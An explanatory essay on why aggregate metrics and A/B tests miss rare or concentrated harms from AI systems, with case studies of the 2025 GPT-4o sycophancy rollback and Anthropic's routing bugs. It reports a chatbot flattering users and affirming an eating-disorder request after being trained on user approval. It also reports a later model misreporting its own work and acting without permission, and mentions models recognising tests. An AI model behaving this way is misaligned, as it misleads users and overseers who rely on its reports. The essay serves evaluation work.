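# Why aggregate health reviews of AI systems miss harms to individuals

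## System-wide metrics, case reviews and the arithmetic of rare harm

An aggregate health review is a periodic check of a whole system's condition, using totals, rates and averages. Companies that run AI systems for the public, such as chatbots, content filters and driverless taxis, use these reviews to decide whether to keep an update, withdraw it or extend it to more people. The reviews rely on system-wide metrics, each a single number that covers all users or events, such as an average satisfaction score, the share of requests that end in an error, sessions per user or crashes per million miles. Many of these numbers come from A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version of its product to one randomly chosen group of users, leaves another group on the old version and compares the averages.

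In a case review, a person, or a model used in place of one, examines one user's record, conversation or complaint and judges whether harm occurred. Reviewers may select cases at random, which is called a random audit and lets them estimate how common harm is across all cases. They may also look for triggers, which are signs that a record needs closer review, or read what people choose to send in.

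The two methods can give very different results for concentrated harm, meaning serious or repeated harm to a small share of the people a system affects. If an update gives a hundred million people slightly better answers but pushes a few hundred into a crisis, the average improves, which accurately reflects the change for the hundred million.

Nobody has settled what a review of a deployed AI system should contain. The US standards agency NIST held three workshops on the question in 2025. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the participants' comments and 87 papers into six kinds of monitoring: whether the system still works as intended, whether the infrastructure holds up, how people interact with the system, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly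 to monitor and how". Human interaction, where most harm to a user would show up, made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. Such neglect would not be surprising, because finding out whether a conversation left somebody worse off takes more work than collecting a server's error logs.

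### Dilution

Suppose a service has 100,000 users and an average satisfaction score of 80 out of 100. One user has a catastrophic experience, and their score drops from 80 to 0. The average falls by 80/100,000, or 0.0008 points, to 79.9992. A dashboard that rounds to one decimal place still shows 80.0.

Reporting the average to more decimal places would not help, because averages also move by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an A/B test with 100,000 users in each group has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the difference between the two averages) of about 0.09 points. That is more than a hundred times the effect of the one ruined experience. Roughly 220 users would have to drop from 80 to 0 before the difference reached the usual threshold of statistical significance. Even then, if the update raised the remaining users' scores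 by an average of a fifth of a point, that would offset about 250 such drops, and the company would record an improvement despite the 220.

LinkedIn found a milder version of this problem in its own experiments. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) points out that most experimentation platforms primarily report average effects. It gives the example of a website with ten users who each visit once a day. A new feature doubles total visits. It may have doubled everyone's visits, or more than quadrupled some people's and reduced other people's, and the reported average would be the same. After examining LinkedIn's tests for more than a year, the researchers found that changes engineers intended to be neutral, such as work on back-end infrastructure, often left the average unchanged but altered how equally activity was distributed. One attempt to promote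 a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average but widened the gap in engagement between members, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it.

Their remedy was to add the Atkinson index to every test. Economists use this index to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and rises toward 1 as the amounts become more unequal. The index works well for shifts between large groups, such as members with strong and weak professional networks. It is much less useful for very rare harm because it is also a single number for the whole user base. Suppose all 100,000 users in the example above score 80 and one of them drops to 0. With its inequality-aversion setting at 0.5, the index rises from 0 to 0.00001. As Saint-Jacques and colleagues interpret the index, a manager with that degree of aversion would give up 0.001% of the site's total activity to prevent the change.

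### The unit of count

Every rate of harm divides the harms by the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened, and those occasions may be counted in messages, conversations, people, doses or miles. Suppose 100,000 users receive 100 messages each, and 0.1% of the 10 million messages are bad. A dashboard that counts messages shows 0.1% whether those 10,000 bad messages went to 10,000 people who got one each and mostly weren't bothered, or to 100 people who got nothing else.

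Counting people instead of messages distinguishes the two situations, but it makes the concentrated one look less serious. 10% of users have received a bad message when the messages are spread out, compared with only 0.1% when they are concentrated. A company that looked only at the per-person rate would conclude that the concentrated version was a hundred times less of a problem. It also needs the distribution, which shows how many bad messages the worst-affected users received.

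The available data on online behavior often show heavy concentration among a few users. Before the 2016 US election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook but made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a research review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), includes both figures and several on how unevenly such exposure is distributed. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to Russian influence accounts. On YouTube, 6.3% of users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. Budak and colleagues were arguing against alarm, and they conclude that a typical user sees even less of this material than the averages suggest. Because of the same skew, they also call for platforms to be held accountable for the tails of the distribution,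 where consumption and the risk of real-world harm are highest. These figures measure exposure, usually judged by the source of a post, and many people in the tail sought out the material, so the figures show where harm could concentrate but not how much occurred.

Chatbot use has a similar tail. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, looking for emotional cues such as signs of loneliness or dependence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that most sampled users engaged in neutral or task-oriented ways, while a small number produced a disproportionate share of the cues. A rate per conversation would not have revealed that. The team had to link conversations to user identifiers, calculate the share of each user's conversations that triggered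 a classifier, and compare randomly chosen users with a group of power users, who had each ranked on at least one day among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Emotional cues are not injuries either, but the study shows how much deliberate work it takes to detect a tail.

In hospitals, even the choice of denominator for a harm rate is unsettled. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists three possible denominators for an AI system that helps with diagnosis or treatment: every output the model generates, every documented decision in which a clinician responds to a recommendation, and every patient encounter in which the system is active. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs. If ten patients in 10,000 were harmed and the system produced 200 outputs per stay, the rate would be 1 in 1,000 per patient but 1 in 200,000 per output,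 and a vendor could truthfully report either figure.

### Outcomes that nobody measures

Dilution and a poor unit of count matter only if the harm is in the data, and often it is not. A company logs clicks, sessions, errors and whatever ratings users submit. It receives no rating from a person who has left the service in distress, and its engagement figures rise when someone cannot stop using it. Automated hiring is an extreme case. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, yet employers need not disclose when they use AI in screening, and nobody counts the decisions it influences. Applicants whom such a system wrongly rejects therefore do not appear in any error rate.

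*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the behavior of a system, the pattern of a person's use and the outcome for that person. For example, a chatbot endorsing whatever a user proposes is behavior, the user asking it for advice more often is a change in use, and a decline in the user's satisfaction with human relationships is an outcome. Company logs contain a lot of data on behavior and use, but these data don't measure outcomes.

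Harm that builds up over weeks is especially easy to miss because it may not appear in any single message. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who shows signs of mental health trouble ten times. If all ten signs appear in one conversation, the user may just be curious about the subject. If they are spread over ten weekly sessions, they may point to a more dangerous pattern, even though the amount of text is about the same.

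If reviewers draw 1% of all messages at random, they have about a 10% chance of drawing at least one of one person's ten messages. Their chance of drawing two or more is about 0.4%, and unless someone tells them that both came from the same person, they will see two unremarkable comments that seem unrelated. A bigger sample would not fix this as long as each message arrives without its history. Reviewers have to sample people, or at least open the full record behind each message they draw.

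The example from Mitchell and colleagues is a thought experiment, and evidence on long-term effects is still thin, partly because private companies hold most of the relevant data. There is more evidence about what happens within a single conversation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports on 810 conversations between chatbots and simulated users with various vulnerabilities. Scores for concerning chatbot behavior rose as the conversations went on, along four distinct trajectories, and the paper concludes that harm in these interactions is "rarely a single-response event". Because the users were simulated, the finding is about chatbot behavior rather than harm to real people, but it is still a good reason to judge whole conversations instead of isolated replies.

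### How many records a reviewer has to read

Suppose the harm is on record and a competent reader would recognize it. The remaining question is whether anyone will open the right file. Let p be the prevalence of the harm, the share of all records that contain it. One record drawn at random misses the harm with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one case is whatever remains:

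1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm occurs in a fraction p of cases, a random sample of n cases has a 95% chance of including the harm at least once when (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, n is very close to 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Prevalence of the harm | Chance that 1,000 random readings include a case | Readings for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
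| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2,995,731 |

If a harm affects 1 user in 100,000, reviewers would need to read the records of about 300,000 randomly chosen users to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. At five minutes a record, that is 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Phang and colleagues followed around 6,000 heavy ChatGPT users at a time when ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users. A random sample of 10,000 weekly users would have had about an 86% chance of including none of them.

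The formula underestimates the number of records needed if the reader overlooks cases. A reader who catches only half of them needs twice as many records. The formula also assumes that the pool is much larger than the sample, and it overestimates the number needed when that isn't true. If a service has exactly 100,000 users and exactly one of them has been harmed, a reviewer who never opens the same file twice still has to read 95,000 files for a 95% chance of finding that case.

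What reviewers sample matters as much as how many they sample. In the example of 10,000 bad messages among 10 million, a random sample of about 3,000 messages has a 95% chance of including a bad one, whether the harm is spread out or concentrated. If reviewers instead sample users and read each user's full record, they need 29 users for the same chance when the harm is spread over 10% of users, but nearly 3,000 users, with 300,000 messages between them, when it is concentrated on 100 people. Reviewers can detect the harm and learn whether it is concentrated with less reading by sampling 3,000 messages, which should turn up about three bad ones, and then reading the full records of the users who received them. If the harm is concentrated, each record will contain 99 more bad messages. Reviewers can reduce the reading further by using triggers, screening and weighted samples to search where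 harm is more likely, but these methods all introduce errors of their own.

A rare harm may not occur at all during an A/B test. Suppose an update seriously harms 1 in every 100,000 people who receive it, and a company tests it on 100,000 users. The chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 37%. In more than a third of such tests, even a perfect review of every record would find no harm, because none occurred. If the company then releases the update to 100 million people, it will seriously harm about 1,000 of them.

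### What a clean record proves

If reviewers read n independent records and find no cases, the highest prevalence still reasonably compatible with that result is about 3/n, which is the upper 95% confidence bound. This is known as the rule of three. Its best-known statement is "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*.

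Their main example, retold in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002), concerns a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan. The established agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The rule puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. Even with the old agent, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions about 78% of the time, so the report hardly distinguishes the two. A decade later, some surgeons were claiming zero mortality for the new keyhole operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use the formula for any series of more than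 30 patients.

AI evaluators now face the same problem as the surgeons. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes safety tests in which 2,000 trial runs of a language model typically produce no failure, and adds that "zero is not a rate". By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 failure in 670 runs. If a developer retrains a model to make a failure rarer and both versions complete 2,000 runs without failing, the developer cannot tell whether the retraining had any effect. Measuring a rate also takes far more runs than finding a first example. To estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 20%, an evaluator needs around 100 failures, and so around 10 million runs. The paper's solution is to amplify the failure artificially until it is common enough to measure, then work back to the original rate.

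Winkler and colleagues object to relying on the rule-of-three bound. They argue that it gives the highest risk the data allow and that people misuse it as an estimate. For the contrast agent, they combine the known risk of the old product with the data from the 167 clean patients. This gives an estimated risk of 0.022% with an upper limit of 0.11%, far below the bound of 1.8%. They also show that a cautious-looking bound can mislead when it is used in a further calculation. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a disorder that affects 1 in 250,000. She was the screening program's first positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the bound as the test's false-alarm rate gives her about a 2% chance of having the disorder, while using their own estimate gives 5%, so the bound made a real illness look less likely. The objection is sound where a comparable earlier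 product exists. For a new kind of harm from a new kind of system, a reviewer has little to start from, and the bound may be the most they can honestly state.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much the result of a 520-prompt test, the size of a well-known public benchmark, should shift the odds between two hypotheses: a given rate of harmful output and half that rate. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean result is strong evidence, shifting the odds almost fourteenfold toward the lower rate. Even a test with exactly one harmful output favors the lower rate almost sevenfold, because a system with the higher rate would produce about five in 520 prompts. If the rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, a clean result shifts the odds toward the lower rate by about a quarter of one percent, whereas one harmful output nearly doubles the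 odds of the higher rate. The two results carry equal weight when the higher rate is about 1 in 750, and below that, one harmful output is stronger evidence than a clean result. Small tests are therefore quite good at ruling out common faults, and it is a mistake to dismiss them altogether. The calculation assumes that the trials are approximately independent, which may not hold if the model recognizes when it is being tested.

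### What one case cannot show

A single reproducible case proves that a system can cause a harm, but Kaur's figures also show that it gives very little evidence of how often the harm occurs. However rare the harm, observing it once can at most double the odds that its rate is a given value rather than half that value.

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 records at random and find one case. The standard 95% interval for the prevalence then runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. For a service with 100 million users, that means anywhere from 2,500 to more than half a million people. A case that arrives as a complaint is even weaker evidence of prevalence, because nobody knows how many other affected people didn't complain. Santoro gives four possible explanations if reports of AI harm doubled in a year: systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or twice as many systems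 are in use. Without a denominator, the reports are consistent with all four.

Reviewers usually can't establish the cause of a harm either. In any large population, some people fall into a crisis every week, including the week after an update. If an A/B test with two equal groups produces exactly one such case, there is a 50% chance that it will be in the group with the new version even if the update has no effect. Better data do not always settle the question. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* discusses a four-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this could be because heavy use harmed them or because people who were already struggling used it more.

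Sometimes a single case is enough to establish the cause. If a log shows that a system sent one customer's medical file to another, reviewers don't need a control group to explain the breach. Case reviews work best for harms like this, where the record shows the mechanism, and worst where the injury is common in the population anyway and the system is one of many influences.

People who use a system notice failures that its makers never thought to measure, so individual cases are also useful when they can't establish rates or causes. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) therefore propose standing channels through which anyone affected by an AI system can report a bad experience, and an organization that looks for patterns as the reports accumulate. They concede that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a fault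 in the system. They also describe an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which accounts of using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after May 2024. An observer could have spotted this change almost as it happened. The posts could not establish how common such use was or what had caused the increase, but OpenAI could have learned from them what to start counting in its own usage records.

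## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's test results before the release were generally good. Small samples cannot explain why OpenAI let the fault through, because anyone who described a bad business idea to the chatbot had a fair chance of seeing it. The tests mostly measured whether users liked the new version, which they did.

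### How OpenAI built and tested the update

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. GPT-4o was the default model. A few days later the company published a longer postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains how it makes an update. Engineers first train the model on example answers. Then they have it write responses to prompts, score each response with several reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

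The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave the model fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful.

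OpenAI already relied heavily on its users' preferences to train GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer. Some staff warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe, but the number of daily users rose so sharply that one person who had worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

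Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as math, coding and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, and experienced staff spent time talking to the model, a step known internally as a "vibe check". Finally, it gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and how people used the model.

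*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the April update went through these steps. Engineers created many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these, later called HH, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. HH did badly in the vibe check, where Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found it too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language.

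The two accounts disagree about how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The decision looks quite different depending on which account is closer to the truth. Managers can do little with a report that something feels off, but they can order a test for flattery if they hear that a model flatters people.

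OpenAI launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

### From launch to rollback

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints started right away. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT answered that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to a later Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations praising hunger and got them.

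By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong with the model's behavior. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about a day. The old system prompt may have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted that prompt and found an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe".

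The rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, called GG internally, partly to keep its gains in math, science and coding. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them.

### Why the metrics missed it

In the previous section's examples of dilution, the harm to a few people is too small to move an average. Here, the model's flattery raised the averages and made the update look better. People tend to like agreement, so they give a more flattering model more thumbs-up ratings and choose it more often in side-by-side comparisons. OpenAI would have reached the same wrong conclusion from a larger A/B test, and been more confident in it.

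The A/B test was also a poor check on the training, because engineers had rewarded the model for replies that users would rate highly, then tested it partly by whether users rated it highly. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on such a test. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. For example, a stranger might judge a reply praising a business plan more neutrally than the person who proposed the plan would.

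The daily return rate had a similar defect. People return to a chatbot because it is useful, but also because it flatters them or they have begun to depend on it. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it tracks returns because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is a reasonable reading for most users, but the rate doesn't distinguish them from users who return because of flattery or dependence.

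The offline evaluations failed for a simpler reason. None of those OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of its launch process. Its safety evaluations, which could block a release, concentrated on malicious users seeking dangerous help, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so OpenAI could readily have built one.

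Timing was another problem, because a thumbs-up records what a user thinks of one reply just after reading it. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. GG came out in late March and HH followed about four weeks later, so OpenAI had at most a month to compare the two on the public. If constant validation worsens someone's judgment over two or three months, a test that short cannot detect it, and the user may well give high ratings throughout.

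An A/B test also compares a new version only with the old one. If the old version already flatters people and the new one flatters them slightly more, the test shows a slight improvement in ratings, and the same thing can happen with every update. Altman's remark about the last couple of updates suggests that something like this had happened. To catch this drift, OpenAI would have needed to hold every new version to a fixed standard for flattery.

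Lambert estimates that OpenAI checked hundreds of signals before the release. He writes that having so many makes it easy for researchers to believe the measurements are complete and to give less weight to whatever they have not measured. Hundreds of favorable signals are much weaker evidence than they seem if most depend on what users like or on skills, such as math, that have little to do with flattery.

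### Complaints on X as a reporting system

Users who complained on X and Reddit found problems that the evaluations had missed. Dai and colleagues treat their posts as an informal version of the reporting channels they propose. Users tested the chatbot on subjects they knew. Some noticed that it had become worse at quantitative tasks, and others showed it endorsing conspiracy theories or the belief that the earth is flat. Many deliberately tried to provoke bad replies, much as a company's hired testers do. One such reply would have proved little, but the posts were hard to dismiss as oddities because thousands of people could try their own prompts and see much the same behavior.

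X also helped aggregate users' complaints. Dai and colleagues conjecture that OpenAI learned from likes, reposts and timeline rankings together that many kinds of users were affected and agreed there was a problem. They call this lucky. Sycophancy affected nearly everyone, and screenshots of it were often funny or outrageous. Many serious faults affect only a small share of users and do not make a popular post.

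Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 people who encounter a fault posts about it on X. A fault that affects all 500 million weekly users would produce 500,000 posts, while one that affects one user in 100,000 would reach 5,000 people and produce five posts. Anyone who reads those five posts and tries to reproduce the fault will almost certainly fail, and may conclude that the complaint was mistaken. The rarer fault could be far more harmful, and OpenAI would still see almost no sign of it on X.

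Dai and colleagues compare the episode with Reddit threads from about the same time on users who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation. OpenAI took no comparable public action in response to those threads. They suggest that individual stories are less persuasive evidence of a fault in the system than many similar posts. They also accept the more obvious explanation that OpenAI could fix the update by restoring an old version but had no such remedy for the delusions. The comparison therefore cannot show how much virality mattered.

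GG is better evidence for their view. It had a milder form of the same fault and had been in public use for about four weeks when HH replaced it. No wave of complaints had forced OpenAI to withdraw it, and the company chose it as the safe version to return to. However, OpenAI spent the weekend after the launch watching its usage data, user feedback and the public reaction, and has not said how much each contributed. It might have found the problem without X, though probably not in two days.

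### The case for overruling testers

Willison (2025), a software developer, concludes in his commentary on the postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert, who researches how companies train language models, has more sympathy for the decision. He writes that models which feel strange are common, that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with them, and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. Relying on qualitative judgments, he writes, "feels risky."

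The risk of launching a model despite testers' unease depends on how often they feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI has not published that figure. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Blocking every update that made testers uneasy would then stop about a third of all updates, and only 12% of those stopped would be faulty. This share, the positive predictive value of the testers' unease, would be low even though they notice most faulty updates.

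Blocking HH would have made users wait for its work on science and coding as well as its personality changes. Lambert asks whether HH might have been a far better assistant for most interactions and a bad one only for personal reflection and debate. People also disagree about what the right personality is. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less effusive GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected to the colder tone that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. One man told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

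These are good arguments against an automatic veto, but they are a much weaker defense of what OpenAI did, because it had more choices than launching HH or abandoning it. It could have delayed the launch to measure the problem testers had complained about, by giving both versions the same 100 foolish plans and counting how many each one praised. If GG had praised 20 and HH 50, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. For a fault this common, a test of that size takes a few days at most, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was already working on sycophancy evaluations. Testers' unease is most useful as a reason to run this kind of test. A positive predictive value of 12% would be acceptable for that purpose, because a false alarm would lead only to a few days of extra testing.

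Lambert also quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon: "When the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right." This is doubtful as a general rule, given how many anecdotes there are. Bezos's explanation, that the company has usually collected its data correctly but measured the wrong thing, is more useful and fairly describes HH.

### Launch decisions since then

In its postmortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give spot checks more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. Most of these measures give OpenAI more information. Only the commitment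 on blocking launches addresses the decision its managers made in April, when they went ahead despite the warning.

Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The company said it had by then adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. The same month, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2. The Journal's sources said these employees wanted time to improve the model, and the sources did not mention a safety warning.

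The clearest sign of change came on September 28, 2026, when OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI had given up a more capable product because of how it behaved, which it had not been willing to do with HH.

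The two decisions differ somewhat, however, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want of it. In this case, the test results matched the researchers' judgment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, makes alignment testing part of internal deployment, when only the company's own staff use a model. This is an improvement on April 2025, but it protects users only from faults that someone has written a test for.

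OpenAI's decision in 2026 to abandon an adult version of its chatbot comes closer to one made on qualitative grounds. Some employees had questioned whether the plan fitted the company's mission, and a senior employee had reportedly resigned over it, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns*. Investors were uneasy too, so it is unclear how much the staff's objections counted. The plan also concerned a product feature, not a new model.

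Neither case shows what OpenAI would now do with a model that scores well but makes its testers uneasy. OpenAI may already have stopped such a model without outsiders knowing, since a company that tests many candidates for each update has no reason to announce the ones it drops.

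## Misrouted requests at Anthropic in August and September 2025

For about a month starting in August 2025, some requests to Anthropic's Claude models produced worse answers than they should have, while others sent at the same moment produced normal ones. The flattery in GPT-4o, by contrast, reached nearly everyone who used ChatGPT. Programmers using Claude got broken code and lost working time, but the harm was limited to degraded service. Anthropic published figures for one of the faults both by request and by user, and anyone who saw only the per-request figures would badly underestimate how many people it affected.

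### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic offers Claude directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same answer quality on each. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs in this infrastructure.

The first was a routing error. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic had set up servers for a planned million-token window for Sonnet 4, one of its main models. From August 5, the system that assigns requests to servers sent some short requests to these long-context servers, and the answers were worse. The postmortem doesn't explain why short requests did badly there.

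At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and extended the fix to every platform by September 18.

The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic put a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token and picking one. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault lasted three days for Opus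 4 and 4.1 and eight days for Sonnet 4.

The third fault, also from late August, affected how the servers picked each token. They used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, excluding the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

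### Counts by request and by user

Anthropic gave five figures for the routing error. One is for Claude Code, its programming tool, in which Claude reads and edits a user's files over many steps.

| What Anthropic counted | Share sent to the wrong servers |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 requests, from August 5 | about 0.8% |
| Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, August 31 | 16% |
| Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon Bedrock, at the peak | 0.18% |
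| Requests through Vertex AI, August 27 to September 16 | under 0.0004% |
| Claude Code users with at least one misrouted message | about 30% |

A fault can affect 0.8% of requests and 30% of users because each user sends many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the 16% describes a single hour and the 30% accumulated over the whole period. The user count also covers only people who used Claude Code in that period, and some of them would have been using other models. Anthropic gave no such figure for people who chat with Claude, who probably send far fewer requests.

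Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups were likely to go there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of the 100,000 requests are misrouted. If each request is misrouted independently, about 550 people have one or two misrouted requests. If whole sessions of 20 requests are misrouted together, only about 39 people are affected, but each has around 20 misrouted requests in a row.

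Stickiness therefore lowers the share of users affected but makes the fault much worse for those it does affect. Claude can often recover from one bad step in a programming task, but 20 consecutive bad steps could ruin an afternoon's work. The 30% figure doesn't distinguish users who had one misrouted message from users who had hundreds. Anthropic acknowledged that stickiness affected some people more severely, but did not publish how many people this was or how many bad answers they received.

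The 30% figure is weak evidence that the fault was concentrated among some users. If requests had been routed independently, with 0.8% going wrong, someone who sent 500 would have had a 98% chance of at least one bad answer, and a regular user of a programming tool can easily send that many in a month. Sticky routing probably confined the fault to some users, although light use and the use of other models would also lower the figure.

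Anthropic's first public description of the problem gave only the share of requests affected. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page dated September 9, attributed the fault to a bug affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with the impact increasing from August 29. That description was accurate for most of August but hard to justify for the worst hour. Claude Code users who read it would have had no reason to guess that nearly a third of the tool's users had received a degraded answer. Anthropic published the user count eight days later, in its postmortem, but has not made such counts standard in its notices. When many of its models began returning errors in June 2026, *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) gave an error rate of around 10% but no number of users.

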